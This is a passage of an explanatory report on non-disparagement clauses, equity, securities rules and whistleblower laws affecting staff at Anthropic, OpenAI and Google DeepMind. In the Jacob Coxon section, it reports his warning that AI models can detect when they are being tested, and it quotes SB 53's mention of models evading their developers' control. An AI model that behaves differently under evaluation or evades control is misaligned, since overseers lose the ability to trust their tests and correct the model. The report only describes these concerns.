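At the end of June 2024, six weeks after OpenAI's exit terms became public, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign similar agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied there in July. He said Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and had also used them in some employment contracts outside the United States.

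McCandlish said this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since June 1. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised concerns about safety at the company.

Severance is money a company offers a departing employee, usually after a layoff or dismissal and in return for a release of claims. If Anthropic had offered three months' pay to an engineer earning $400,000, refusing to sign would have cost her $100,000 but not her vested equity. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's release. Someone who resigns often gets no severance offer, so many of the people most likely to leave in protest would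 never have seen Anthropic's clause.

Anthropic's silence clauses were fairer than OpenAI's but probably also easier to enforce, because Anthropic offered employees new money for their silence rather than equity they had already earned.

The July promise covered only safety concerns, so a former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's military contracts or its treatment of staff could not be sure that it protected her. In October 2024 Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its main safety rules, a commitment not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also said that people would be free to reveal the existence of any non-disparagement clause it did use. The commitment is clear and public, but a company can rewrite its own policy, so a former employee bound by an old agreement would be safer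 with a signed waiver.

### What Anthropic's staff hold

Anthropic's final prospectus lists two kinds of award, according to EconoTimes. The values below use the $83 offer price.

| Award | Shares | Value | What someone who leaves can lose |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Stock options | 1.77 billion | $147 billion, before about $5 billion to exercise them | Unvested options on departure, and vested ones if she doesn't exercise in time |
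| RSUs | 1.03 billion | $85 billion | All of them, unless they vest before she leaves |

As of November 19, 2026, none of these RSUs had met their length-of-service requirement. Dividing their value by 5,300 employees gives about $16 million each, although actual holdings vary widely. This gives employees a strong reason to stay at Anthropic that doesn't depend on any clause about criticism. Some of the options are probably unvested too, so the total that depends on staying is likely higher.

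Employees other than the co-founders also receive a special class of voting stock, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The stock lets them vote on a few matters but carries no economic rights, so a critic who lost it would lose no money.

McCandlish's statement rules out the kind of threat OpenAI made, but it doesn't cover the ordinary ways of losing vested options. If Anthropic's option agreements follow the standard form, a researcher who never signed a non-disparagement clause could still lose her options if she misses the 90-day deadline to exercise them or the company fires her for leaking a test result.

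A company's board usually has final authority to interpret its equity plan. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of the directors. Directors chosen this way may be less tempted to punish a critic to protect the share price, but the trust is unlikely to hear about a dispute over one person's options.

The listing brought one new kind of clawback. Nasdaq requires companies to recover certain executive pay that was based on financial results the company later had to correct. This rule doesn't cover ordinary researchers, and criticising the company doesn't trigger it.

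### How the listing changed sales

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Until then, a former employee needed the board's approval to sell. Once her shares are free of the lock-up, she can sell them through a broker, whatever she has said about the company.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that the rules for first-day sales put current and former employees in one group with consultants and non-founder directors and officers. The rules capped sales at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. By contrast, OpenAI's earlier tender offers let current employees sell up to five times as much as former ones.

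Most of the stock is still locked up. MarketWatch lists four more releases between December 15 and February 2, covering up to 1.3 billion shares in total. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. These figures include shares held by outside investors, so they don't show how much of an employee's stake is released on each date.

Suppose the former employer of Nora, the invented researcher, lists its shares at $40 on the same terms. She can sell 3,000 of her 30,000 shares on the first day for $120,000 before tax, more than the $90,000 she paid to exercise her options. If she then publishes a warning and the price falls by 10%, her remaining shares lose $108,000 in value. She also probably can't insure herself against the fall, because lock-up agreements commonly ban hedging.

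A lock-up is still much less useful for punishing critics than control over a tender offer, because its dates are set in advance and apply to whole groups of shareholders. The investment banks that run the listing can usually release people early, but they have little reason to use that discretion against a former researcher.

Companies can also cause delays after a lock-up ends. Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale*, a model text for prospectuses, explains that shares issued before a listing are often "restricted securities", which holders can sell publicly only if the shares are registered or an exemption applies. Before a sale under an exemption, the company's lawyers often have to confirm that the exemption applies and have the restriction removed. A company could be slow to do this for someone it dislikes, but a long delay would be hard to justify because securities law sets the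 conditions and the company can't add new ones.

Insider-trading law creates the most awkward new limit for a whistleblower. Employees and former employees may not trade on important information that the company hasn't published. Nora knows that her company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. If that fact would matter to investors, selling her shares and then revealing it could be a crime. If she reveals it first, she has to sell at whatever the shares are worth after the news.

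The advice to sell first and speak later therefore works best for people with the least to reveal. Someone who wants to argue from public information that the whole industry is moving too fast can usually sell beforehand, but someone who has discovered a concealed failure often can't. She may also hesitate to ask the company whether she is free to trade, because the question could alert it to what she knows.

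An employee can reduce the problem by arranging sales early. US rules let her set up a written trading plan that sells her shares on a fixed schedule, but only while she knows nothing important that is secret. Unless she is a director or officer, she must wait at least 30 days before the first sale. A safety researcher could use such a plan to reduce her stake steadily, so that she has less to lose if she later finds something alarming, but she would have to set it up before she finds it.

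Listed companies also tend to ban their staff from trading for several weeks around the end of each quarter. These bans can delay a sale, but they generally apply whether or not an employee has criticized the company.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon is the best-known former Anthropic employee to warn the public. If he had stayed, his first equity would have vested around November 2026, the month the company listed. The size of his grant isn't public.

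He worried mainly about competition between AI companies. Mills reported his view that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" and may skip steps in overseeing their models. He said models can now detect when people are testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

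Coxon's case is evidence against the strongest claim about golden handcuffs, that nobody would give up unvested equity at one of the world's most valuable companies. But it can't show how many people stay for the money.

His case provides almost no evidence about whether a threat to vested equity works, because he had no vested equity at Anthropic. It also can't show that he spoke because he had none, since he might have published the same warning after his first vesting date. Testing this would require comparing many people who left shortly before their equity vested with similar people who left shortly after. Even that comparison might miss the effect of a stake built up over several years, because only a few months of equity would be at stake.

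Independence also trades off against knowledge, because under a vesting cliff only the newest employees can leave without any stake, and they have usually seen the least. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, although he had worked at OpenAI before. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock. These researchers had more experience to draw on, but also more to lose if the stock price fell.

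Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which complicates his claim to independence. A warning that damaged only Anthropic could help OpenAI, its main rival. But he warned about the people building AI in general, which is as likely to hurt OpenAI as to help it.

The same equity also offers a small test of whether OpenAI will keep its promises. OpenAI still controls private sales of its shares, so criticising the industry could have put his ability to sell at risk. If OpenAI lets him sell in the next tender offer on the same terms as everyone else, other former employees will have one more reason to trust it.

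### DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

Two Google DeepMind researchers resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts for the same lifelong silence clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

*The Washington Post* first reported the protest that followed. The clause bars staff from criticising the company and continues to apply after they leave. Many had signed it as a condition of getting the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion group about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One told the *Post* that the public "deserves to know" about the technology and often learns about its harms only from staff.

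The clause bans criticism, though some coverage misleadingly calls it a non-disclosure agreement. Staff would still have a separate duty of confidentiality if Google removed the clause.

Google told the *Post* that it doesn't plan to enforce the clause after people leave and that it has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google has begun changing new contracts but has left the old ones in place. IBTimes UK describes the change more narrowly, saying that it ends restrictions on new hires after they leave, so new contracts may still limit what people say while they work at Google.

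| Employee | What she signed | Google's position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee | The lifelong clause | It doesn't plan to enforce the clause |
| Current employee on an old contract | The lifelong clause | It won't enforce the clause after she leaves |
| New hire | A contract without the lifelong clause | No ban on criticism after she leaves |

A company's statement that it has no plan to enforce a clause is weaker than removing the clause, because plans and executives change. If English law governs the contracts, which is likely for staff in London, a former employee who spoke out because of Google's assurance would have a good argument that suing her would be unfair. But English courts often let a company withdraw such an assurance for the future if it gives reasonable notice. A critic who plans to write about Google for many years would therefore be much safer with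 an amended contract.

British whistleblower law also voids contract terms that prevent certain protected reports, but much ordinary criticism falls outside it.

Google might have left the old contracts alone because amending them would take legal work across a large workforce, and it may also want to keep the limits on what current employees say. Neither reason is very persuasive for former employees, since one short letter could release all of them. Google could still use defamation law against damaging falsehoods. If it doesn't intend to use the clause against former employees, keeping it does little for Google except make people cautious if they haven't heard the assurance or don't trust it. One employee told the *Post*, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

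### Sofia Liguori and the fear of a lawsuit

*‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) tells the story of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who spoke publicly before Google told its staff that it would not enforce the clause. She joined DeepMind's London office in May 2023 and worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she urged colleagues to oppose Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel.

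Liguori believed the contract made Google complicit in genocide in Gaza. Google has denied that its work with Israel is aimed at secret or especially sensitive military uses, such as weapons and intelligence. She failed to persuade executives to end the company's role and left in 2026.

She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". She spoke anyway. In the first week of November, a Google executive told staff in Britain that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise the company.

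Her case also shows the weakness of promises that cover only safety. She objected to a customer and how it might use the technology, not to a dangerous flaw in a model, so Anthropic's 2024 assurance might not have helped someone with her complaint. Google's assurance is broader because it covers criticism of the company in general.

Liguori's fear of a lawsuit was reasonable even if Google would probably have struggled to win much. To collect more than token damages, Google would normally have had to prove that her remarks cost it money, which is difficult for a company of its size. But English courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's legal costs, and even a successful defence can take years. Google can afford a long case and the risk of losing it far more easily than a research engineer can.

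### The effect of the clause without trapped shares

DeepMind is a useful comparison with OpenAI because shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, trade publicly. Google generally pays staff in restricted stock units (RSUs). Once these vest, current and former employees can sell the shares without waiting for a tender offer. If staff still feel silenced, Google's control over share sales can't be the reason.

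| Company and period | When staff made the promise | Cost of refusing | Main risk of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until May 2024 | On leaving | Vested equity, under the contract | Loss of vested equity and a claim for legal fees |
| Anthropic, until mid-2024 | On accepting severance, or on joining in some countries | Severance pay or the job | A claim for breach of contract |
| DeepMind, old contracts | On joining | The job | A claim for breach of contract |

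The protest is fairly good evidence that a ban on criticism can worry people even when it doesn't threaten their shares, but much weaker evidence of how many warnings the clause prevented. The employees who spoke to the *Post* anonymously still worked at DeepMind and could lose their salaries and unvested RSUs if Google dismissed them, so they might have stayed anonymous even without the clause. Many employees may also have known little about the clause, or forgotten it, until the October resignations, so it may not have been what kept them quiet before then.

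Being able to sell shares doesn't protect a critic from a lawsuit. A former employee who has sold $2 million of stock no longer has to worry about a tender offer, but a court can still order her to pay damages from the proceeds. Someone with few savings has less to lose in damages but may be less able to pay a lawyer. Longer exercise windows and open share sales would therefore have done little for Liguori, who needed Google to give up its right to sue.

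Anthropic's listing puts its former staff in a position closer to that of former DeepMind staff. As their shares come out of lock-up, the company will have less influence over when they can sell, and old promises of silence will matter more by comparison. Both companies could easily address this by sending everyone who signed such a promise a binding release that covers all lawful criticism, including criticism unrelated to safety.

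## The US securities rule against silencing agreements and the complaint about OpenAI

The United States already had a rule against one kind of silencing agreement when OpenAI's exit documents became public in 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 to stop companies discouraging people from reporting breaches of securities law. Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to apply the rule to their company, and a bill in Congress would create a similar rule for AI companies generally.

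### How Rule 21F-17 works

Securities law mostly requires companies to tell investors the truth. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects. Rule 21F-17 stops companies from using contracts to get in the way of such reports. Its main sentence, set out in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, has five parts:

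1. "No person" may break the rule, so it binds private companies as well as listed ones.
2. It bans "any action to impede" a report. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement is the example in the text, but the SEC also objects to companies that merely ask people to sign one.
3. It protects any individual, including a former employee or a customer.
4. The report must go directly to the SEC's staff.
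5. It must concern a possible violation of securities law, though the person reporting doesn't have to prove one.

In its first case under the rule, against the engineering contractor KBR in 2015, the SEC decided that the wording of a confidentiality statement was enough to break the rule, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement*. KBR made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could lose their jobs for discussing their interviews without permission. The SEC knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of the statement, and of no attempt to enforce it.

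No court has tested that reading. Every company the SEC has accused of breaking the rule has settled, according to the law firm Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). A company that contested the accusation could argue that a clause it never enforced did not impede anyone.

### Monolith, J.P. Morgan and the size of the penalties

*Think Because You Are a Private Company*, a law firm's note on the case, describes Monolith Resources as a private energy and technology company in Nebraska with 236 employees. The law firm Willkie counted 22 separation agreements that concerned the SEC, all signed between 2020 and 2023. The agreements let former employees report to the government but made them give up any award for doing so.

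If a former employee's report led to a $10 million penalty, she could normally collect between $1 million and $3 million. Monolith's clause would have made her give up all of it. The SEC (2023) found that the clause broke the rule because the awards exist to encourage people to come forward. Monolith paid $225,000, or about $10,000 per agreement, without admitting or denying the findings. It also told former employees that they could still collect awards.

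J.P. Morgan Securities paid far more, $18 million, over agreements with its clients. From 2020 to 2023 it regularly asked clients to sign a confidential release if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The release let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). An agreement that allows only "responding" to regulators therefore doesn't satisfy the rule.

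These penalties are small for a leading AI company. The J.P. Morgan penalty, the largest the SEC has imposed for impeding reports, equals about 0.02% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation in early 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth more than seven times Monolith's penalty. A company like OpenAI would probably worry more about the publicity and having to write to everyone who signed the agreements than about a fine.

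Enforcement also depends on who runs the SEC. It brought a record 11 cases over efforts to impede whistleblowers in the 2024 fiscal year, out of 32 since 2011. In September 2024, seven companies agreed to pay a combined total of more than $3 million, according to the National Law Review. The first case under the current chair, Paul Atkins, came in May 2026, more than a year after he took office. Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, paid $148,000 because about 148 departing employees had waived their right to whistleblower awards in return for severance. Troutman takes the case as a sign that the rule remains a priority. One small settlement is weak evidence of that, but it shows that the SEC hasn't abandoned the rule.

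### The complaint about OpenAI

One or more whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI in June 2024. The complaint itself is confidential, but on July 1 their lawyers sent a seven-page letter about it to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, which The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made public. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the law firm's press release, lists four alleged violations:

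1. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
2. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Staff had to keep agreements secret even though those agreements broke securities law.
4. Staff had to give up awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The exit release that Vox published best supports the fourth allegation, because it took away award money much as Monolith's agreements did. OpenAI also put more pressure on people to sign than Foot Locker did, since it threatened their vested equity while Foot Locker only withheld severance. The release's secrecy clause fits the third allegation. The first two probably rest on other agreements in the complaint, because the release allowed reports to agencies.

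The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one. They also wanted OpenAI to tell current and former employees about the violations and their right to report, and to correct its "culture of secrecy". In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, their lead lawyer, Kohn (2024), said the complaint also sought an investigation of any misconduct that the agreements had kept employees from disclosing.

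OpenAI had already dropped its threat to vested equity by then. The lawyers argued that this didn't settle the matter, because the SEC had penalised KBR even though KBR agreed to fix its wording.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, took up the complaint after the whistleblowers gave his office the letter. Grassley (2024) asked Sam Altman for OpenAI's revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Records of such requests could support the second allegation.

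OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May. Bloomberg had described the May message more narrowly, as leaving mutual clauses in place. Grassley's staff had also asked for the company's past and current agreements but had not yet received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). A week later, two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, sent OpenAI their own questions, including some about its employee handbook and its hotline for concerns (Orrick, 2024).

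OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. It allows reports to the SEC and any other agency that enforces the law, and bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. This answers much of the complaint for current staff, but the policy doesn't mention journalists or the public. OpenAI also promises to investigate misconduct, but refers disagreements with business decisions, such as product launches, to the teams responsible. A researcher who thinks a launch is reckless but doesn't violate the law or company policy would end up taking her concern to the people who planned it.

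By early December 2026 the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that the SEC wouldn't confirm it had received the complaint, saying it doesn't comment on such submissions. This silence doesn't show that the complaint failed. Foot Locker settled almost two years after removing its clause in June 2024, and the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty. It could still penalise OpenAI for its 2024 exit documents as late as spring 2029, although the long silence makes that less likely.

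### Why unenforceable agreements still work

Trahan and another House Democrat, Jan Schakowsky, also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to study how confidentiality agreements affect reports to the government. GAO published *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* in March 2026, after 21 months of work. GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers, and reviewed the agencies' documents and data.

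Most of the specialists said that broad or unclear agreements discourage people from reporting. They said even an unenforceable agreement can do this, because the employee may not know it is unenforceable. Specialists from two organisations said legal fees discourage people from asking a lawyer. Some employees also fear that speaking will get them blacklisted across their field, which no ruling on the contract would prevent.

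The six organisations gave GAO their informed opinion, and GAO didn't try to measure how many people stay silent. It chose the organisations by judgement, so their views may not be typical. But their explanation is consistent with what the former OpenAI employee did in asking permission before mentioning the non-disparagement clause.

If many employees stay silent because they don't know they can report, the most useful part of an SEC settlement may be the letter to everyone who signed the agreement. The Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department have both published statements that contracts can't block reports to them, but those statements help only employees who find them. Of the four agencies GAO studied, only the SEC reported taking direct action against the agreements.

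### The five questions

| Question | Answer under Rule 21F-17 |
|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Anyone, including former employees of private companies |
| Which dangers count? | Possible violations of securities law |
| Does it cover public disclosure? | No, only reports to the SEC |
| Does loss of equity count as retaliation? | Threatening equity to stop a report breaks the rule, but the rule doesn't give the equity back |
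| Does it void the silencing contract? | Not directly, though a related law probably blocks its use against reports to the SEC |

If Nora's company skipped the safety test but told investors it had run it, and the test mattered to them, she may have evidence of securities fraud. The rule then protects her report, even if the company is private. If the company promised the test only to its own staff, skipping it may be just as dangerous to the public but probably isn't a securities matter.

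A stock market listing makes the rule more useful to safety staff. Anthropic must now publish regular reports to investors, and an employee who knows that a report misdescribes the company's safety work can tell the SEC. Jacob Coxon's warning would still fall outside the rule, because he didn't accuse anyone of misleading investors.

The rule doesn't help Nora if she gives the same evidence to a newspaper. She may also lose an award if she goes to the SEC too late. A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*.

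If Nora's company cancelled her shares because she went to the SEC, the agency could fine the company and seek a court order against future violations. SEC officials told GAO that they can't reverse a firing or other employment action, so Nora would have to sue to recover her loss. She would be in a stronger position if the company sued her for breaking the contract, because Section 29 of the Securities Exchange Act generally prevents companies from enforcing contracts that violate the SEC's rules. The company could probably still enforce an otherwise valid confidentiality clause over her newspaper interview.

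### Retaliation laws, trade secrets and the labour board

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities violations and certain other frauds to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The law now covers staff at Anthropic, SpaceX and Alphabet, but generally not at OpenAI, which is private. An employee must first complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and can go to federal court if the government takes more than 180 days to decide. OSHA handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 laws, and most of its successful cases end in settlements. In 2023 it recorded 891 outcomes in favor of employees but made only 23 findings that an employer had probably retaliated.

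The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies and lets an employee sue directly for reinstatement and double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this protection to people who had reported to the SEC before the company punished them, so a researcher who tells only her manager is not covered. Both laws ban discrimination in the terms of employment, which could include cancelling a current employee's stock grant. A former employee who loses shares has a harder argument, since neither law mentions equity.

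Another federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, covers more than securities fraud. It gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of any law. Nora could use it to show an internal test result to a state attorney general. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or about dangers that don't involve breaking the law, and the company might still try to sue her for breach of contract.

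The National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to act together over their working conditions, went further in *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had offered 11 laid-off workers severance in return for broad promises of confidentiality and non-disparagement. The board held that merely offering such an agreement was illegal, even in a workplace without a union. But the decision doesn't help most managers, and a warning about danger to the public may not count as a dispute over working conditions.

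Legal support for *McLaren Macomb* has since weakened. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 but took no position on the board's new standard, and in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had interpreted the decision broadly. The withdrawal didn't overrule the decision, but the board could do so in a later case. A researcher who has already signed a severance agreement should get current legal advice before relying on the decision to speak out.

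## Laws in force for AI safety warnings in California, New York, the EU and Britain

The securities rule protects reports about misleading investors, but a company may have a dangerous AI model without misleading anyone or breaking any law. Laws in California, New York, the EU and Britain go further, and they differ most on whether a researcher can take her warning to a newspaper.

Suppose Omar, the invented researcher who needs $771,000 to exercise his options, worked on safety testing and told his manager that the company's newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company released the model anyway, which was legal as far as he knew. He resigned and told a newspaper. The company then refused to give him more time to exercise his options, though it had just done so for two other leavers. It later left him out of a tender offer in which he had hoped to sell some shares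 he already owned.

### Who can report a danger under California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In January only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other leading labs have probably passed the threshold too, but companies seldom publish how many calculations they use in training.

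Under SB 53, only a "covered employee" can report a danger that breaks no law. A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by a model that escapes control and losses after someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading of California's law would cover everyone in information security, while a narrow one would cover only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. The law excludes contractors, although labs use them for safety testing. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

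SB 53 doesn't mention former employees. If an employee reports a danger and the company punishes her for it after she leaves, she can argue that the law protected the report when she made it. Someone who first reports a danger after leaving has a weaker argument, because she no longer has any responsibility for the company's risks.

The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, which has three parts:

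1. The model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage.
2. The harm would come from a single incident.
3. The model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

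Omar's warning about biological weapons fits this definition well, but a warning about a model that helps human criminals carry out cyberattacks wouldn't, however much damage the attacks do. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the Institute worries that people will stay quiet because they can't tell whether a new kind of risk is large enough.

SB 53's threshold also excludes serious harms that are not catastrophic. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she was right about the launch, concerns like hers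 would rarely meet SB 53's test.

### Reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in any industry and any role. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of any law or regulation. She can report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Her employer may not punish her for making such a report or because it expects her to make one.

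SB 53 makes this older law more useful by adding rules for AI companies whose violations employees can report. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If Nora's company skipped a test that its framework promised, it broke the law, and any employee could report it without proving that the model was dangerous.

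This may help more AI staff than the rule on catastrophic risk, because it is much easier to check whether the company ran a promised test than to estimate how many people a model might kill.

Section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets. It doesn't stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information, and a company could easily claim that an unpublished test result is a trade secret. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk is better protected.

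### Contracts and remedies in California

SB 53 bans any contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It also bans enforcing such a contract, so companies can't rely on one they wrote before 2026.

However, a contract can still forbid an employee to criticise the company in a newspaper. OpenAI's 2024 exit release allowed reports to government agencies, so SB 53 would probably not have voided the release's ban on public criticism. A company might also avoid SB 53's rule by sending an exit agreement after the employee's last day, when it can argue that she is no longer a covered employee.

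A covered employee who is fired after reporting a catastrophic risk has to show only that the report contributed to her firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

The court can also order the company to suspend the disputed conduct while the case continues, and must consider whether that conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. Someone whose options lapse in 90 days might benefit more from an order preserving them than from damages years later.

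Section 1102.5 sets a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee. The Institute contrasts this with the $1 million limit on fines for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A $10,000 fine would matter little to a company that saves $1.2 million by punishing a critic, although the critic can also sue for what she lost.

A report may also result in no action. The Institute notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law. Large developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel and report its use to directors every quarter, but the Institute thinks companies could often work out who made a report.

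### How SB 53 might apply to recent dismissals

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have filed a public lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower section. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employee reports each year from 2027, so there are no figures yet on how many people have used the section.

Devin Kim's suit against xAI came too early for SB 53 and relies on section 1102.5 instead. Kim moved to the safety team full time in July 2025, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, so he would probably have been a covered employee under the law. SB 53 would have let him report a danger from biological weapons without linking it to another law. It would have helped less with his research on racial bias, which isn't a catastrophic risk.

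The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn would have a harder case, because SB 53 doesn't protect sending confidential material to an outside safety organisation, which is what OpenAI accuses them of. But if they had warned their managers about a catastrophic risk and those warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed them for the alleged leak alone.

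### New York's broader test of danger

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers more people than SB 53. Its definition of an employee includes former employees and many independent contractors (Justia, *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition*, 2022). But the person must generally have worked in New York, and the largest American AI labs are headquartered in California.

In New York, an employee can report either a suspected violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to the text in Case Western Reserve University's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025). The law sets no minimum number of deaths. Before the legislature amended it in 2021, an employee needed both an actual violation and a danger to the public, according to JD Supra. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, and that New York is the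 exception.

The employee may report, or threaten to report, to a supervisor or a public body. Public bodies include Congress but not newspapers. The Institute doubts that the term "federal authority" in SB 53 includes Congress. The employee must normally try to notify her employer before going to a public body, but she need not if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger or that her supervisor would destroy evidence.

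No court appears to have settled whether refusing a former employee more time to exercise options, or a place in a share sale, counts as retaliation under New York's amended law. The law bans employers from penalising former employees or discriminating against them "in any other manner", which seems broad enough to cover both refusals. But its example for former employees is harm to their current or future employment, and Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021) described the protection in those terms. A company would argue that an option extension has nothing to do with anyone's job. The former employee could reply that an example doesn't limit the general rule.

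Under New York's Section 740, a whistleblower has two years to sue and, if she wins, can recover lost pay and sometimes punitive damages, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*. The law doesn't expressly void contracts that bar people from speaking out.

New York's new AI law, the RAISE Act, adds no whistleblower protection of its own. None of the ten sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) concerns employees. The section headed "Loss of equity" almost certainly copies SB 53's rule that a fall in share prices isn't property damage.

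The RAISE Act bill originally had a section on employee protections. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the governor's 2026 amendments removed it, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says an earlier amendment did. The act will still help employees when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, because they can use section 740 to report companies that break it.

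### The EU's protection for public disclosure

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law. From August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders and people whose work has ended. It protects them when they report a breach of certain EU laws, including one that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work because of the report.

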